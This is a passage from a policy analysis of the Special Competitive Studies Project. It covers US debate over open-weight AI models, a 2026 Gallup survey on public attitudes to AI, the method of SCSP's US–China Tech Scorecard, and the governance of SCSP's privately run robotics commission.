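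Open American models that only matched the Chinese ones would do little additional harm, because attackers can already download those. An American company that published a more advanced model would shorten the time defenders have. The case for open American models is therefore much stronger for ordinary business tools and models slightly behind the frontier than for frontier models.

The US government has so far not restricted open models. Mozilla wrote that officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights in the same weeks. Supporters of open models want the government to do more. Hedlin wants safer open models to become a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a "safe harbor", a rule that protects people from legal liability if they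 meet set conditions. The underlying worry, according to Williams (2026) in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, is that the United States bet on frontier models and might be losing ground to cheaper alternatives.

### The 2026 survey with Gallup

Diffusion also depends on whether people want the technology. In June 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed 3,152 American adults on the web for SCSP, and the two published the results in September. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives these main findings:

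- 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025.
- More than twice as many people had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person.
- 66% supported creating programmes to teach workers AI skills on the job.
- Trust in AI remained low and had hardly changed, while optimism about its effect on the economy, productivity and jobs had fallen.

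A rise of eight points in a sample of this size is unlikely to be chance. But the rise is in confidence, and people who have used a chatbot a few times may overrate what they know. The decline in optimism is easier to trust because another poll found something similar. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, a survey with Bentley University, more people than in past years said AI did more harm than good and that it would reduce the number of American jobs.

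These results are awkward for an organisation that wants Americans to adopt AI faster. Use and familiarity rose while optimism fell, so more exposure is evidently not enough to win people over. SCSP can fairly cite the popularity of training in support of its own proposals. But in the 2025 survey for SCSP, Gallup also found majorities in favour of government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts, whereas SCSP had told the incoming Trump administration that January to take a "minimalist" approach to regulation.

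The same survey's findings on security were more favorable to SCSP. Vigers and Lall reported in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States, though people who fear this can still want strict rules at home.

### How the technology scorecard works

In 2022 SCSP published a "gaps analysis" comparing American and Chinese technology in twelve fields, which it updated in 2025. In 2026 it replaced the analysis with the Tech Scorecard, which uses the same method for every field. The commission had proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in 2021, and SCSP presents the scorecard as a trial of the work that council could do.

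SCSP scores each country on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What SCSP asks |
|---|---|
| Innovation leadership | Who is inventing and improving the technology? |
| Industrial capacity | Who can produce it at scale, with secure supplies? |
| Market ecosystem | Who has the customers and investment to sustain it? |
| Talent pipeline | Who trains, attracts and keeps the people? |
| National leverage | Whose government does most to help the industry? |

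Analysts choose measures for each dimension and rate each measure's importance as high, medium or low. They collect data from public sources and subscription services, and use expert opinion where data are missing. They then score each country from 1 (negligible) to 5 (dominant) on every measure and judge the direction of the trend. Finally, they weight the scores by importance and combine them into one score per dimension, again from 1 to 5.

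There is no overall score, so analysts decide which country is ahead by looking at how many dimensions each leads and by how much. SCSP has a good reason for this, since a single score would have to assume how much talent is worth compared with factories. But it makes a phrase such as "decisive lead" a judgement based on five numbers, each of which already depends on several judgements. SCSP calls its results "objective rankings" in one part of the method paper but admits in another that expert judgement makes them partly subjective.

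SCSP's robotics assessment, *The Robot Deficit*, gives China a decisive lead in robots for advanced manufacturing. The United States still leads narrowly in innovation, one of the five dimensions assessed, because of simulation software and AI models that turn what a robot sees and hears into movement. China leads in the other four. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, has started about 100 university courses in robotics and has a state plan for the industry. SCSP faults the United States for relying on imported parts and lacking a national robotics strategy.

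A narrow lead like the American one in innovation can depend entirely on how the measures are weighted. The scores in the example below are illustrative. Measures of high importance count three times as much as those of low importance, and measures of medium importance count twice as much.

| Measure | US score | China score | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and simulation | 5 | 3 | High (3) | Medium (2) |
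| Precision gears and motors | 2 | 4 | Medium (2) | High (3) |
| Patents for humanoid robots | 3 | 4 | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| **US result** | | | **3.67** | **3.17** |
| **China result** | | | **3.50** | **3.67** |

The first weighting puts the United States slightly ahead. The second, which gives gears and motors more weight than software, puts China clearly ahead using the same data. Reasonable engineers could defend either weighting. SCSP's overall verdict is much more robust, because the United States would have to overtake China in at least two more dimensions to lead in most of them.

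The choice of measures can matter more than the weights. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China also has more than 100 million factory workers, compared with fewer than 13 million in the United States, so both countries installed between two and three new robots per thousand workers. The total is the right figure for judging which country could produce more weapons in a long war, but the rate per worker is more useful for judging whether American factories are slow to automate, and it shows no Chinese lead. Measuring installations against the value of goods produced would favour China again.

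Some of SCSP's other measures are weak. China has recently filed five times as many humanoid robot patents as the United States, but Chinese local governments have often paid companies to file patents, so the count is a poor measure of quality. SCSP also treats a projected 2.4 million unfilled American manufacturing jobs as a talent problem. The figure matches a 2018 forecast by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, who lowered it to 1.9 million in 2024. A worker shortage also gives employers a reason to buy robots, so SCSP could equally have counted it as a source of American demand.

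The scorecard's treatment of national leverage is partly circular. SCSP has long wanted the United States to adopt national strategies for important technologies, and the scorecard rates the country lower for not having one. But a strategy is an advantage only if it works, and China's support for chips included Wuhan Hongxin, a company that collapsed in 2021 without producing any chips, despite billions of dollars in planned investment.

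SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) covers four other technologies:

| Technology | SCSP's verdict | Where China is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Slight American lead | National mobilisation |
| Biotechnology | American lead, but narrowing | Manufacturing and state strategy |
| Autonomous vehicles | China offsets America's better technology | Industrial capacity and deployment |
| Small modular reactors | America leads in innovation, China in building | Industry, workforce and state backing |

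In all of these, and in robotics, SCSP found America better at inventing and China better at producing, organising or both. The pattern is plausible and fits what happened with solar panels. It would be more convincing if SCSP tested the scorecard on older contests, such as memory chips in the 1980s, to see whether high scores predicted the winner.

### The fusion, quantum and robotics commissions

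SCSP has also revived the commission format in which its staff first worked together, starting with a commission on fusion energy. Bajraktari chaired it with Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Jim Risch, a Republican. In October 2025 they called for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion. In December SCSP published a report on the fusion industry's supply chain.

The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy covers computing, sensing and networks that use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales. Its subject overlaps with the business of Schmidt's company SandboxAQ.

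SCSP held a summit on robotics in October 2024. The summit helped to inspire a memo to the incoming administration, Abigail Kukura of SCSP told The Robot Report, a trade publication. On 17 March 2026 SCSP launched the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing. Bajraktari chairs it with Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. SCSP gave it four tasks: a national plan for public and private investment, a larger skilled workforce, measurable targets for the use of robots, and policies to support American suppliers of hardware and software.

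In *SCSP launches National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing* (Demaitre, 2026), Martijn Rasser, an SCSP vice president, discussed the workforce task and said that factories mostly lacked people who could operate and maintain robots. He said workers could learn these skills at community colleges or in apprenticeships, and that employers should stop asking for degrees. He also suggested treating laid-off technology workers as a "talent surplus" for automation. Some will make good robotics engineers, but a programmer in San Francisco may not want the location or pay of a technician's job in Ohio.

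The commission released its preliminary report, which has ten findings, in October 2026. SCSP summarizes the message as a need to turn America's lead in AI into an ability to build and deploy robots at scale. This agrees with the scorecard, but SCSP is responsible for both, so the agreement adds little independent support. The final report is due in March 2027.

### A private commission with a federal-sounding name

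The robotics commission has almost nothing in common legally with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, although their names begin the same way and both have a chair from SCSP's current or past leadership.

| | AI commission, 2018 to 2021 | Robotics commission, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | None; a project of SCSP |
| Appointment | By members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries | No appointment by law |
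| Money | Defence budget | SCSP alone |
| Meetings and records | Open by law, after a lawsuit | No legal duty to open them |
| Members from companies or investors | 7 of 15 | 10 of 14, besides the co-chairs |
| Final report | Congress and the President | The public, with briefings for officials and others |

The robotics commissioners include people from Nvidia, AMD, General Motors and Boston Dynamics. The other four come from universities and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, SCSP's partner on its 2023 framework for AI regulation. None represents a trade union, although Slotkin said at the launch that the commission would protect workers.

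The commissioners' interests differ. The Commerce Department has been considering tariffs on imported robots, which would help some American manufacturers but raise costs for a buyer such as General Motors. FANUC America, whose president is a commissioner, belongs to a Japanese company but is spending $90 million on a new site in Michigan, so it would gain from a policy that favoured robots made in America and lose from one that favoured American-owned firms. This mix of companies should make it harder for any one of them to dictate the commission's advice. But they would all benefit from more public money for robots, and nobody on the commission has the job of arguing against it.

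Some commissioners are also connected to lobbying. Demaitre (2026), in *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress*, names Path Robotics and Mytra among the founders of Robots for America, the industry coalition that launched at SCSP's Expo in May. Both companies have an executive on SCSP's commission. Federal conflict-of-interest law, which left Schmidt a good deal of freedom at the AI commission, does not apply to these commissioners in this role.

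A private commission has advantages. SCSP could choose people who knew the subject, begin without waiting for Congress to provide money and promise a final report within a year. The AI commission took seven months to hold its first meeting. Two sitting senators co-chair SCSP's commission and can introduce its proposals as bills. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also had members of Congress and the AI commission did not, but the two got a similar number of provisions into the same defence act.

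The public loses most in openness. Rasser said that staff of the Congressional Robotics Caucus can observe the commission's proceedings and that SCSP will publish the reports. Many private groups offer less, but the observers invited are people SCSP wants to persuade. Reporters and rival companies have no right to attend, or to see which proposals the commissioners rejected and who opposed them. The presence of two senators does not change this, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that advise the executive branch, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the advisory committee law did not cover even a private bar association committee that regularly vetted judges for the Justice Department.

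SCSP has been open about running the commission, naming itself in the launch announcement and telling Demaitre that it was the only funder. Confusion is more likely later, when a company or politician quotes "the National Security Commission on Robotics" without mentioning SCSP. A reader could easily assume that Congress had created the commission and that someone other than its sponsor had picked the members. This gives SCSP some of the authority of a federal commission without the duties.

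Congress may create a robotics commission of its own. In February 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan and Bob Latta introduced the National Commission on Robotics Act, and two senators from each party introduced a companion bill around the start of June. The commission would study competition with other countries, supply chains, the workforce and partnerships with industry, much the same topics as SCSP's commission. The robotics industry is in favour. Beard (2026), who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, told the House science committee in April that competing against subsidised foreign firms without government help was "unilateral disarmament". Brendan Schulman, Boston Dynamics' policy chief and a member of SCSP's commission, called a congressional commission a key step towards a national strategy.

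In March, the month SCSP launched its commission, a Commerce Department agency also consulted the industry, bringing together a hundred people from more than 60 organisations to discuss AI and robotics, according to the House Science Committee (2026). A statutory commission would come after both efforts, unless Congress decides after reading SCSP's final report that it no longer needs one. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Unless members attach it to another law, as Stefanik did with the AI commission in 2018, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two months before SCSP's commission is due to report.
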